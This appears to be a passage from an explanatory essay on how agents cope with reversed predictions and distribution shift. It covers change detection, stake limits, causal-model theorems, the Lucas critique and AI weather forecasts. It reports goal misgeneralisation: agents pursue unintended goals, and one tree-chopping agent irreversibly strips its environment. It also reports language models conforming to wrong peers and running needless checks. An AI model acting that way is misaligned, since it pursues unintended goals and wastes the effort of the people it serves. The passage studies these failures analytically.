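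*Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023), the developers' later account, reports that the agent even repeated a wrong route after its partner had left. The paper attributes this to training with only near-perfect experts. That makes sense, because following the partner was always right in training. The agent had no reason to learn what to do when following brought penalties, so it behaved like the bettor who gives reversal no chance.

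The developers suggest training with a mixture of partners, some with different aims, so that the agent learns whom to follow. Their results offer some evidence that this could work. In a small, simple world, an agent that trained for long enough stopped depending on its partner and found the right order by experimenting. In the main training, the tasks kept getting harder, so following the partner remained worthwhile.

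Shah and colleagues call this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation. A system keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training. They tested more varied training as a remedy in CoinRun, a simple video game. An agent trained with the coin always at the far end of the level learned to run to the end, and typically ignored a coin placed halfway. Varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level during training was enough to make the agent look for the coin wherever it was. However, this remedy requires designers to think of the relevant variation beforehand.

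*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes leaving that search to an adversary, which looks during training for situations where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. If a simulated mouse always runs to the corner where the cheese used to be, the adversary puts the cheese somewhere else. It might give the sphere-visiting agent a misleading partner, but only if the designers had included such partners among its options.

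Later studies have found other learners that depend too much on a partner. In *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (2026), every learner with access to an expert beat the best solo learner during training. But one type, which combined the expert's choices with its own experience when deciding what to do, later did worse than a comparable learner that had worked alone. This happened because its knowledge of places the expert never visited was unreliable, not because the expert had misled it.

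*Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) found that language models working in groups made poor use of their peers' records and were swayed instead by superficial features of the current answers. They also tended to agree with peers who were wrong, even when this contradicted their own knowledge.

### Detecting a reversal

A standard way to catch such changes is the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, give its rule as

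Wₙ = max{0, Wₙ₋₁ + ln(f₁(xₙ)/f₀(xₙ))}

Here f₀ is the probability of the latest observation if nothing has changed, and f₁ is its probability if the change has happened. The test raises an alarm when W passes a threshold. For the betting agent, each loss adds ln 3 to W and each win subtracts ln 3, so the test is a counter that goes up by one for a loss and down by one for a win, but never below zero. Because the counter stops at zero, a thousand good bets in the past don't delay the alarm the way they did for the agent that pooled its record.

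The threshold sets the balance between false alarms and delay. These figures come from an exact calculation of the counter's average behaviour, assuming the counter is at zero when the reversal starts.

| Alarm when counter reaches | Average bets between false alarms | Average bets to detect a reversal | Capital left, staking 50% | Capital left, staking 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 20 | 3.1 | 27% | 84% |
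| 3 | 72 | 5.0 | 12% | 76% |
| 4 | 232 | 7.0 | 5.3% | 68% |
| 5 | 716 | 9.0 | 2.3% | 61% |
| 6 | 2,172 | 11.0 | 1.0% | 54% |

Each step down the table makes false alarms about three times rarer and adds two bets to the delay. No test can improve much on that trade-off. As Halme and Koivunen explain, when false alarms are rare, the average delay can't be much shorter than ln γ / I, where γ is the average time between false alarms and I is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the average evidence of the change that each observation provides. For the reversal, I is 0.55, so tripling γ raises this minimum delay by about two bets.

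False alarms also waste time. Suppose the agent stops betting for 20 rounds after each alarm to check whether anything is wrong. With the threshold at 3, it would be idle for about 22% of the time when nothing is wrong, and with the threshold at 5, about 3%. The better setting depends on how often reversals occur, which is usually unknown.

When losses compound, a long delay in detecting a change does disproportionate harm. Halme and Koivunen describe a version of CUSUM for this case, in which the penalty grows exponentially with the delay. If each further bet adds 1.5 times as much penalty as the one before, a delay of ten bets is almost nine times as bad as a delay of five. Their version adds a constant to the counter at every step, so it raises an alarm sooner.

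A change-point model calculates the probability that a change has happened. Before each observation, it allows for a small chance, ρ, that the change is just beginning, then updates the probability by Bayes' rule. With ρ at 1 in 1,000, the betting agent would calculate that a reversal was more likely than not after six straight losses. This method is best if changes arrive at the assumed rate. In one of Halme and Koivunen's simulations, where false alarms were equally rare for every method, CUSUM had the shortest worst-case delay, while the Bayesian methods were faster for changes that came later. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025) notes that no method can have the shortest delay for every time of change.

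These calculations assume that the agent knows its accuracy before and after the change. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) covers cases where the agent doesn't know these accuracies, and derives a limit on the detection delay that depends on the possible ordinary condition most similar to the new one. If the betting agent knew only that its ordinary accuracy was at least 60%, it would have to distinguish 25% from 60% instead of from 75%. Each bet would then provide less than half as much evidence, so detection would take more than twice as long for the same rate of false alarms.

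Better observations can shorten the delay in detecting a change, but they cost money. Lubenia and Banerjee (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Constrained Experiment Design*, consider a monitor that can choose between cheap, weak checks and expensive, informative ones. Their method limits how often the monitor uses each check before the change, yet its delay stays within a constant of what it could achieve with the best check alone. *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Efficient Experiment Design and Unknown Post-Change Model* (2026) extends the result to cases where nobody knows exactly what the new conditions will be.

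All of this requires knowing the outcomes. In *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2023) present a test that can detect a harmful change in a classifier's inputs from as few as ten examples. But they point out that nobody can identify a concept shift, such as a reversal, without the correct labels.

### Shorter memories, smaller stakes and asking for help

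An agent can also adapt without an explicit test by giving old results less weight. If the weight of each bet halves every ten bets, the agent's estimate of its accuracy falls from 75% to 50% after about ten reversed bets. It steadily reduces its stakes during those bets, so it keeps roughly 15% of its capital. In ordinary times, however, the estimate depends on so few bets that it varies by about 8 percentage points either way, and the resulting errors in the agent's stakes reduce its growth rate by roughly 13%. If the weights halve every 100 bets, that reduction is only about 1%, but the agent needs about 100 reversed bets for its estimate to fall to 50%.

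Limiting the stake works even if the agent never notices anything.

| Stake | Capital after ten ordinary bets | Capital after ten reversed bets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 3.70 | 0.015 |
| 25% | 2.60 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 1.57 | 0.58 |

Halving the stake lowers the growth rate by about a quarter and leaves 13 times as much money after a reversal. That is a good trade for anyone who isn't sure that the regime will last. An agent can also cap its stake without seeing any outcomes or having a theory of what might change. But an agent that stakes 10% through a long quiet period gives up much of the growth it could have had. Over 100 ordinary bets, its capital would typically grow about 90-fold, compared with about 480,000-fold at the full stake.

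Abstaining is the extreme form of a cap, but it is hard to know when to abstain. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask an expert for its next move when its confidence was low. This always improved the agent's results, even when it asked very rarely. But the agent often started asking only after it had made its mistake. A reversed predictor like the betting agent would be even harder to help this way, because its confidence might not fall at all.

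Checking a source also takes resources, and language models often check when it isn't worthwhile. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven models 324 scenarios in which they had to decide whether to rely on an imperfect partner, check its work or help it. In 32 scenarios where a test wasn't worthwhile, Gemini 3.8 Flash ran one 26 times and Claude Sonnet 5 ran one 29 times. Of the models' 108 unnecessary tests, 61 would not have improved any later decision. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 97% of the scenarios, so at least one current model can do the task well. But the prompts stated how each partner behaved and the cost of every action, which an agent facing an unexpected reversal wouldn't know.

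### One irreversible error can be worse

In the betting example, a run of reversed predictions does more harm than one bad forecast partly because no single bet can ruin the agent. In other situations a single error can be ruinous, as it was for Russell's chicken.

Under Kelly's rule, one error can also do enormous damage if the agent is overconfident. An agent that believes it is right 99% of the time stakes 98% of its capital, so one loss leaves it with 2%. That is about as bad as ten reversed bets at 75% confidence. A completely certain agent would stake everything and could lose it all on one bet. The claim that a run of reversed predictions can do more harm than one bad forecast therefore holds only for errors of similar size that the agent survives.

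Irreversible losses often come at the end of a run of reversed predictions. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to chop trees in a small grid that holds up to ten trees. With five trees standing, a new one appears with a chance of about 22% per step. With none left, the chance is one in a million. The agent learned to chop quickly before it learned to hold back, usually stripped the grid bare, and recovered only after a long time with almost no reward. When they set the lowest regrowth rate to zero, felling the last tree was irreversible and the agent never recovered. It had reached the last tree through a series of actions that each earned it a point.

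### A run is easier to detect than a single miss

The agent loses a quarter of its bets in ordinary times, so one loss is almost no evidence that its environment has changed, and it would be wrong to change course after each one. Evidence builds up during a run of losses, so in principle the agent can stop before the run is over.

This is a real advantage, particularly when predictions reverse. Suppose the agent's accuracy fell to 50% instead of 25%, a change it had given a 1-in-1,000 chance. It would need about 48 bets to consider the change as likely as not, compared with 13 for the reversal. At the old stakes, it would then have 0.1% of its capital left, compared with about 0.5% after the reversal. Coin-toss predictions lose less per bet but can do more damage in total because they take longer to notice. Reversal is the worst fault over a fixed number of bets, but not necessarily for an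 agent that is watching for changes.

Even with detection, the reversed run does more harm than the single miss in this example. With a 10% stake and the quickest alarm in the CUSUM table, the agent keeps 84% of its capital, compared with 90% after a single loss. The gap is small, though, and a reversal would do little harm to an agent that could settle its bets one at a time, see each result immediately and change its stake freely. Reversals are most dangerous for systems that learn their results late or can't easily change what they do.

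### A reversed signal is useful once someone recognises it

An agent that recognises a reversal can invert its predictions and again multiply its capital by a typical 1.14 per bet, but no agent can expect to profit from betting on a coin toss.

Even after the agent notices the reversal, it still has to recover its earlier losses. If it notices after 13 bets at the old stakes, it needs about 42 more bets, all correctly inverted, to get back to its starting capital. The reversal may also end before then, leaving the agent like a trader who starts betting on past losers just as past winners begin to outperform again.

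Inverting is also simple only when there are two possible answers. With the spheres, the correct route is a loop that an agent can follow in either direction, so travelling the anti-expert's route backwards earns the same penalties. Five spheres allow 12 possible loops. If the agent knew that all the anti-expert's moves were wrong, it could rule out 11 of them, because only one loop shares no link with the anti-expert's. With six spheres, three loops would remain. If the anti-expert were wrong only most of the time, the agent could not safely rule out any loop after seeing the route once.

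## Whether coping with change requires a causal model

Inverting a prediction helps only if the relation it relies on has exactly reversed. To handle many kinds of change, a system has to work out how each one affects the outcome, which seems to require knowing what causes what. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved a version of this claim in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), showing that an agent that decides almost optimally after every one of a very large set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. But most real systems face far fewer changes than the theorem assumes, and some cope well without a full causal model.

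### What the theorem says

Regret is the amount by which an agent falls short of the best possible policy under the same conditions. If U is the payoff,

δ = E[U under the best policy] − E[U under the agent's policy]

The theorem covers "local interventions", which alter a variable by a rule that depends only on its own value, such as setting it to a fixed value or adding a constant to it. The theorem also covers mixtures, in which one of several interventions happens at random with known probabilities.

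Suppose an agent's regret is at most δ under every mixture of local interventions. Then someone who knows the payoffs and sees only the agent's decisions can work out a causal model whose probabilities P′ are close to the true ones:

|P′(vᵢ | paᵢ) − P(vᵢ | paᵢ)| ≤ γ(δ)

Here vᵢ is the value of a variable and paᵢ the values of its direct causes. The bound γ(δ) is zero for a perfect agent and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. A model recovered from an imperfect agent may leave out weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to keep regret low.

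The proof assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment that determines its payoff, which is true of labelling a photograph but not of driving a car. It also assumes that no single decision is best in all conditions, since an agent could otherwise always make that decision without knowing anything about the environment. The variables are assumed to have finitely many values and to include all common causes, though the agent need not observe them all. The theorem holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions are a few finely balanced ones in which a variable can change without affecting any decision.

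The agent is also told which intervention has occurred. This makes the result stronger, because an agent that isn't told about a change still needs all the knowledge it would need if it were told. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had a known treatment. To judge those patients' risks without fresh trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

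### Two machines and a rush order

An invented example shows how decisions can reveal causes. A workshop has two machines, A and B. Its records show that each works half the time. The other machine works 80% of the time when one is working, but only 20% of the time when one is down. These records would look the same whether A drives B or B drives A.

An agent with two machines decides whether to accept a rush order. Accepting earns 2 if both machines work, loses 1 if only one works, and loses 2 if neither does. Refusing earns nothing.

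Now suppose somebody switches A off with probability q and otherwise sets both machines running. The agent knows q but not which of the two happened. If p is the chance that B works when A is forced off, accepting the order earns on average

q · (p − 2) + (1 − q) · 2 = 2 − q · (4 − p)

A perfect agent accepts when q is below a switching point of 2/(4 − p) and refuses when q is above it. If the switching point is 0.526, p is 0.2, so B usually stops when somebody turns A off. If it is 0.571, p is 0.5 and turning A off makes no difference to B. The table gives the switching points for all four tests of this kind.

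| With probability q | Otherwise | Switching point if A drives B | Switching point if B drives A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A forced off | Both forced on | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| A forced on | Both forced off | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| B forced off | Both forced on | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| B forced on | Both forced off | 0.80 | 0.59 |

An observer could therefore work out which machine drives the other without looking at either one. The general proof uses the same method, moving back through the causes one at a time.

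If the agent isn't perfect, its switching point gives a less precise estimate of p. If it can lose up to 0.1 per order compared with the best decision, a switch at 0.526 is consistent with any p from about 1% to 39%. If it can lose only up to 0.01, the range narrows to about 18% to 22%.

### What doesn't follow for one change or a few

Suppose the only changes in the same workshop are that somebody forces one machine on or off, with no mixing. Whichever machine drives the other, refusing is best if either is forced off, and accepting is best if either is forced on. An agent following this rule has zero regret under all four interventions, yet an observer can't tell from its decisions which machine drives the other.

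An agent can cope perfectly with several changes without a causal model if the same decisions happen to suit every plausible causal structure. Richens and Everitt expect agents that handle a smaller set of shifts to have learned some causal knowledge, but they don't prove how much. Invariant risk minimisation coped fairly well with the reversed colours of the digits, and it only had to learn to ignore colour.

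In the theorem, "learned a causal model" means only that the agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct the model. The agent might store that information as a long list of decisions and never use it for anything else.

The theorem also doesn't imply that training will produce such an agent. If the workshop's records are the only data, no learning method can determine which machine drives the other without further assumptions, so none can guarantee low regret under all the mixtures. Richens and Everitt draw the same conclusion about transfer learning, in which a system trained in one setting has to work in another. In their example, a system learns to predict labels from features, and the labels cause the features. The system can't learn that causal direction from the original setting's data alone without further assumptions, but in principle it can if it also has unlabelled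 data from the new settings.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

A second theorem concerns agents that face many goals in an environment that stays the same. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent able to achieve enough multi-step goals must have learned to predict the effects of its actions. Each goal is a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability that an action in one state leads to another, an observer can estimate it from the agent's choices with an error of at most

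√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 7 percentage points. Even if the agent is only half as likely to succeed as the best possible one, the error is at most 10 points.

In the proof, the agent faces pairs of goals and chooses one from each. Suppose a robot's grip sometimes slips. The robot can press a left button and then aim for at most k successful grips in the next 100 tries, or press a right button and aim for more than k. It should press the button for the more likely result. If its choice changes when k is about 60, it must in effect contain the information that its grip works about 60% of the time.

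This knowledge is causal in one sense, because the agent can use it to predict what would happen if it acted differently. But it doesn't distinguish the causes within the environment. A robot could know what each button does to the workshop as a whole without knowing whether A drives B. The theorem also assumes that the probabilities never change, so it doesn't cover what happens when the grip wears out.

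Agents that pursue only immediate results are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind can always pick the action most likely to work next without its choices revealing anything about how likely that action is to work.

### Later extensions

Researchers have since loosened the restrictive assumptions behind both theorems. The second originally covered only agents that see their whole environment and never choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended it to agents that see only part of their environment or sometimes choose at random. Randomising therefore doesn't let an agent avoid learning about its environment, although it makes the observer's estimates less accurate.

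In 2025, Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the first theorem to tasks in which decisions affect the environment, which brings it closer to covering problems such as driving. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that aren't told which change has occurred. They have to infer the change from their own experience, so whatever they know about their environment must be in their memory.

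That inference can be ambiguous even for an agent with a correct causal model. In *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026) give the example of a fair coin that starts landing heads 75% of the time. Something might be turning half the tails into heads, or it might be turning all the tails into heads and half the heads into tails. Both explanations fit the new results equally well, but their predictions differ if the coin itself also changes. If it would now land heads 90% of the time without interference, the first explanation predicts 95% heads and the second 55%.

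One method assigns a probability to each possible change and updates it as evidence arrives, while also planning what to do next. The problem provably keeps the mathematical form that standard planning programs rely on. However, the agent must start with a causal model and a set of possible changes.

Outside observers face a related difficulty in predicting what an agent will do after its environment changes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, by Bellot, Richens and Everitt, shows that watching a competent agent in familiar conditions gives only bounds on its behaviour after a change, because agents with different causal models may behave identically until the change happens.

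### The Lucas critique

Economists made a similar argument decades earlier, in which the missing cause was people's expectations. Robert Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that people base their decisions partly on what they expect the government to do. A change of policy therefore changes the relations that economists fitted under the old policy, so those relations predict the new policy's effects poorly. Lucas's argument is a special case of Haavelmo's point about the throttle table.

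The best-known example is the relation between inflation and unemployment. In data from before the 1970s, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, which suggested that a government could accept more inflation in exchange for more jobs. A simplified model shows what could go wrong. Suppose that

unemployment = 6 − ½ · (inflation − expected inflation)

with everything in percent. While people expect 2% inflation, an economist who records only inflation and unemployment will find that unemployment = 7 − ½ · inflation. On that equation, raising inflation to 6% should cut unemployment to 4%. It may do so at first. But once people expect 6%, unemployment returns to 6%, and the country has higher inflation and no extra jobs.

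US official figures show the old relation holding in the 1960s and failing in the 1970s.

| Year | Inflation | Unemployment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1961 | 1.0% | 6.7% |
| 1969 | 5.5% | 3.5% |
| 1975 | 9.1% | 8.5% |

In the late 1960s, Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps reasoned from how workers and firms form expectations that the trade-off between inflation and unemployment would not last. This is a good example of using a causal account to anticipate a break that the data didn't yet show. It isn't a clean test, though, because the sharp rise in oil prices in 1973–74 also pushed up both.

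Many other fitted relations have survived changes of policy. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, reviewed the literature and found little evidence that the critique mattered for the relations economists had tested. Estrella and Fuhrer (2003), in *Monetary Policy Shifts and the Stability of Monetary Policy Models*, found that some models with explicit expectations, which were supposed to withstand policy changes better, were less stable than simpler models fitted to past data.

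Fitted economic relations may remain stable through policy changes because most of those changes are small. Rudebusch (2005), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, simulated economies in which the Lucas critique was true by construction. Realistic changes in US monetary policy altered the fitted relations so little that ordinary statistical tests would usually miss the difference. The stability of these relations therefore doesn't refute Lucas, but someone forecasting through a modest policy change could often have used them safely.

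### Do causal models adapt faster?

A causal model might still have an advantage after a change if it can relearn more quickly. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues conjectured in 2020 that the correct causal model adapts fastest, because a change usually affects only one mechanism. In *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2021), Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues tested this for one cause and one effect, and found that the correct model doesn't always adapt fastest.

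Le Priol and colleagues compared two models that fitted the original data equally well. The causal model stores P(X) and P(Y | X), and the reversed model stores P(Y) and P(X | Y). Suppose each variable has 20 possible values and something changes how often each value of X occurs. The causal model has to update only the 20 numbers in P(X), while the reversed model has to update all 420 of its numbers. They measured how far each model's numbers had to move, which largely determines how fast it learns. The squared distance was at least 20 times larger for the reversed model.

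The result is less clear if something changes Y instead, so that Y no longer depends on X. The causal model must change what it predicts for every value of X. The reversed model must change too, because Y no longer carries any information about X. Either model can need the larger change, depending on the starting and new probabilities.

In one set of 100 simulations, the reversed model consistently learned faster after a change to the effect. The causal model had a larger advantage after a change to the cause, so it still learned faster on average when both changes were equally common. When the starting probabilities were chosen differently, the causal model had only a slight advantage after changes to the cause, and neither model had a consistent advantage after changes to the effect.

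These models adjusted all their numbers a little after each observation. A learner that first identified which mechanism had changed might do better, and Le Priol and colleagues suggest this as a next step. The study refutes the general claim, but it covers only pairs of variables, so it doesn't show how often causal models would be slower in practice.

### Weather forecasts beyond the training data

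Weather forecasting lets us compare the two kinds of model on the same task. Physics-based forecasts use known laws to calculate how air moves, heats and cools, with fitted approximations for details such as small clouds. AI weather models learn to predict the next state of the atmosphere from decades of past weather. They need much less computing power to run, and they beat the leading physics-based forecasts on many standard measures.

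Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether an AI model could forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. They retrained the model, FourCastNet, without any tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the three strongest classes, and then had it forecast Category 5 storms. It underestimated their strength, so it had not learned to extrapolate from weaker storms. Such an error is dangerous because people would prepare for a much milder storm.

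The AI model did better when its training data lacked strong storms from only one ocean basin. It had some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms in that basin, apparently because it had learned from strong storms elsewhere.

AI weather models show a similar weakness when real weather breaks records. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) compared several of them with the main physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The physics-based forecast had smaller errors for record heat, cold and wind at nearly all forecast ranges. The AI models tended to predict temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold ones, and their errors were larger when a record was broken by a larger margin.

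These results favour the physics-based model, but its causal structure may not be the only reason. Many AI weather models are trained to minimise average squared error, which encourages forecasts close to the average of the possible outcomes. A network trained differently might underestimate extremes less, even if it had learned no more physics.

AI models have also coped with some unprecedented weather. In April 2024, a storm in Dubai brought about twice the highest rainfall for that region in the training data of GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind. Sun and colleagues later found that GraphCast had forecast the storm accurately eight days ahead. They attributed this to the model having learned from similar storms in other regions, and found no sign that it had extrapolated from weaker ones. In *Validating Deep Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events*,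 Pasche, Wider and colleagues (2025) found that AI models predicted the record 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave about as accurately as the physics-based forecast at particular places, but less accurately over the whole region and period. The AI models were substantially better on a severe North American winter storm that year.

Some AI models also respond sensibly to artificial changes. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2024) added disturbances, such as a steady source of heat in the tropics, to the inputs of the AI model Pangu-Weather. The simulated atmosphere responded much as physical theory predicts, although the model's training data contained no such isolated disturbances. This is better evidence of causal knowledge than ordinary forecast accuracy, because the researchers intervened on the inputs.

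An AI model can learn relations that hold in a new place or after an unfamiliar disturbance, without anyone giving it the equations. In these tests, it had trouble mainly with conditions more extreme than any found anywhere in its training data. Physical laws still apply in those conditions, which gives the physics-based model an advantage, even though its fitted approximations may be less reliable there.

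### Can pure prediction favour the wrong variables?

*The Predictive-Causal Gap* (Liu, 2026), a single-author preprint based on small simulated systems, makes a more sweeping criticism of predictive learning. It argues that a system trained only to predict will often track its surroundings instead of the thing it is supposed to model, and that making the system larger won't help. The concern is reasonable, but the paper's main example and its test under changed conditions are much weaker evidence than they appear.

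The example has two variables, a system s and its environment e:

next s = 0.05 · s − 0.90 · e + noise

next e = 0.98 · e + noise

The learner has to summarise both variables in a single number and then predict that number's next value. It can choose s, e or a mixture. The prediction errors below are Liu's, and the last column is derived from the figures in the paper.

| Summary | Variance | Prediction error | Share of variance predicted |
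| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s alone | 2.312 | 0.174 | 92% |
| e alone | 2.525 | 0.100 | 96% |
| Best mixture | 0.074 | 0.074 | Under 1% |

The mixture has the smallest error only because it hardly varies. The learner could do about as well by predicting the same number every time. The mixture also gives s slightly more weight than e, which contradicts the theorem the example is meant to prove. If the learner had to predict as large a share of the variance as possible, e would still do slightly better than s.

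In these equations, e is a cause of s, and s has no effect on e. Someone with a perfect causal model who wanted to predict s would therefore watch e closely. Liu uses "causal" in an unusual sense, to describe a summary that depends only on the system.

The test under changed conditions used 100 small networks. About half learned to predict both the system and its environment, and the rest only the system. Liu then tripled the rate at which the environment's fluctuations die away and doubled the size of its random disturbances. The median error rose by a factor of 1.82 in the first group and didn't change in the second.

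This result doesn't show that the first group had learned the wrong thing, because its task included predicting the environment, which had become noisier. If the networks predicted one step ahead and Liu scored each group on its own task, as the description suggests, the error of even a forecaster that knew the true equations would have risen by a factor of about 1.92. A fairer test would compare both groups' errors on the system alone.

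Liu also looked inside the networks and classed 55% of the first group as tracking mainly the environment, compared with 24% of the second. Liu acknowledges in the supplement that this signal is weak. When Liu required the link with the environment to be at least 5% stronger than the link with the system, only one of the 51 networks in the first group and none of the 49 in the second qualified.

A narrower version of the claim holds despite these problems. Nothing makes a predictive system favour the variables its users care about unless its training specifies them.

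### What a causal model cannot supply

A wrong causal model may be worse than none. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) found that giving a learner the correct causal structure helped when it could see only part of its environment or faced new layouts. Giving it a corrupted structure was worse than giving it none.

Suppose, for example, that machine A drives machine B in the workshop. An agent with no causal model might learn from the records only that each machine works 80% of the time when the other does. It would predict B correctly when somebody switches A on, but would be wrong about A when somebody switches B on. An agent that firmly believed B drives A would be wrong in both cases.

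An agent can have a correct causal model and still not know when a change will come or how large it will be. This was partly the momentum traders' problem, since understanding why the strategy crashes wasn't enough for them to predict how strong the effect was about to become. An agent can also fail to use the causal knowledge it has, as happened in some of the language models' forecasts.

The mechanisms in a causal model can change too. If someone rewires the workshop so that B drives A, the old model fails just as an old correlation would. If someone connects both machines to a third, the model is missing a variable. Richens and Everitt exclude this second kind of change from their theorem, along with changes to the selection of cases that reach the agent.

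A causal model helps more the longer its mechanisms outlast the correlations they produce. In weather forecasting the difference is very large, because the laws of motion are the same in a record storm as on a calm day. In economics it is smaller, because people can change how they form expectations, and a causal model built on the old expectations then needs refitting too.
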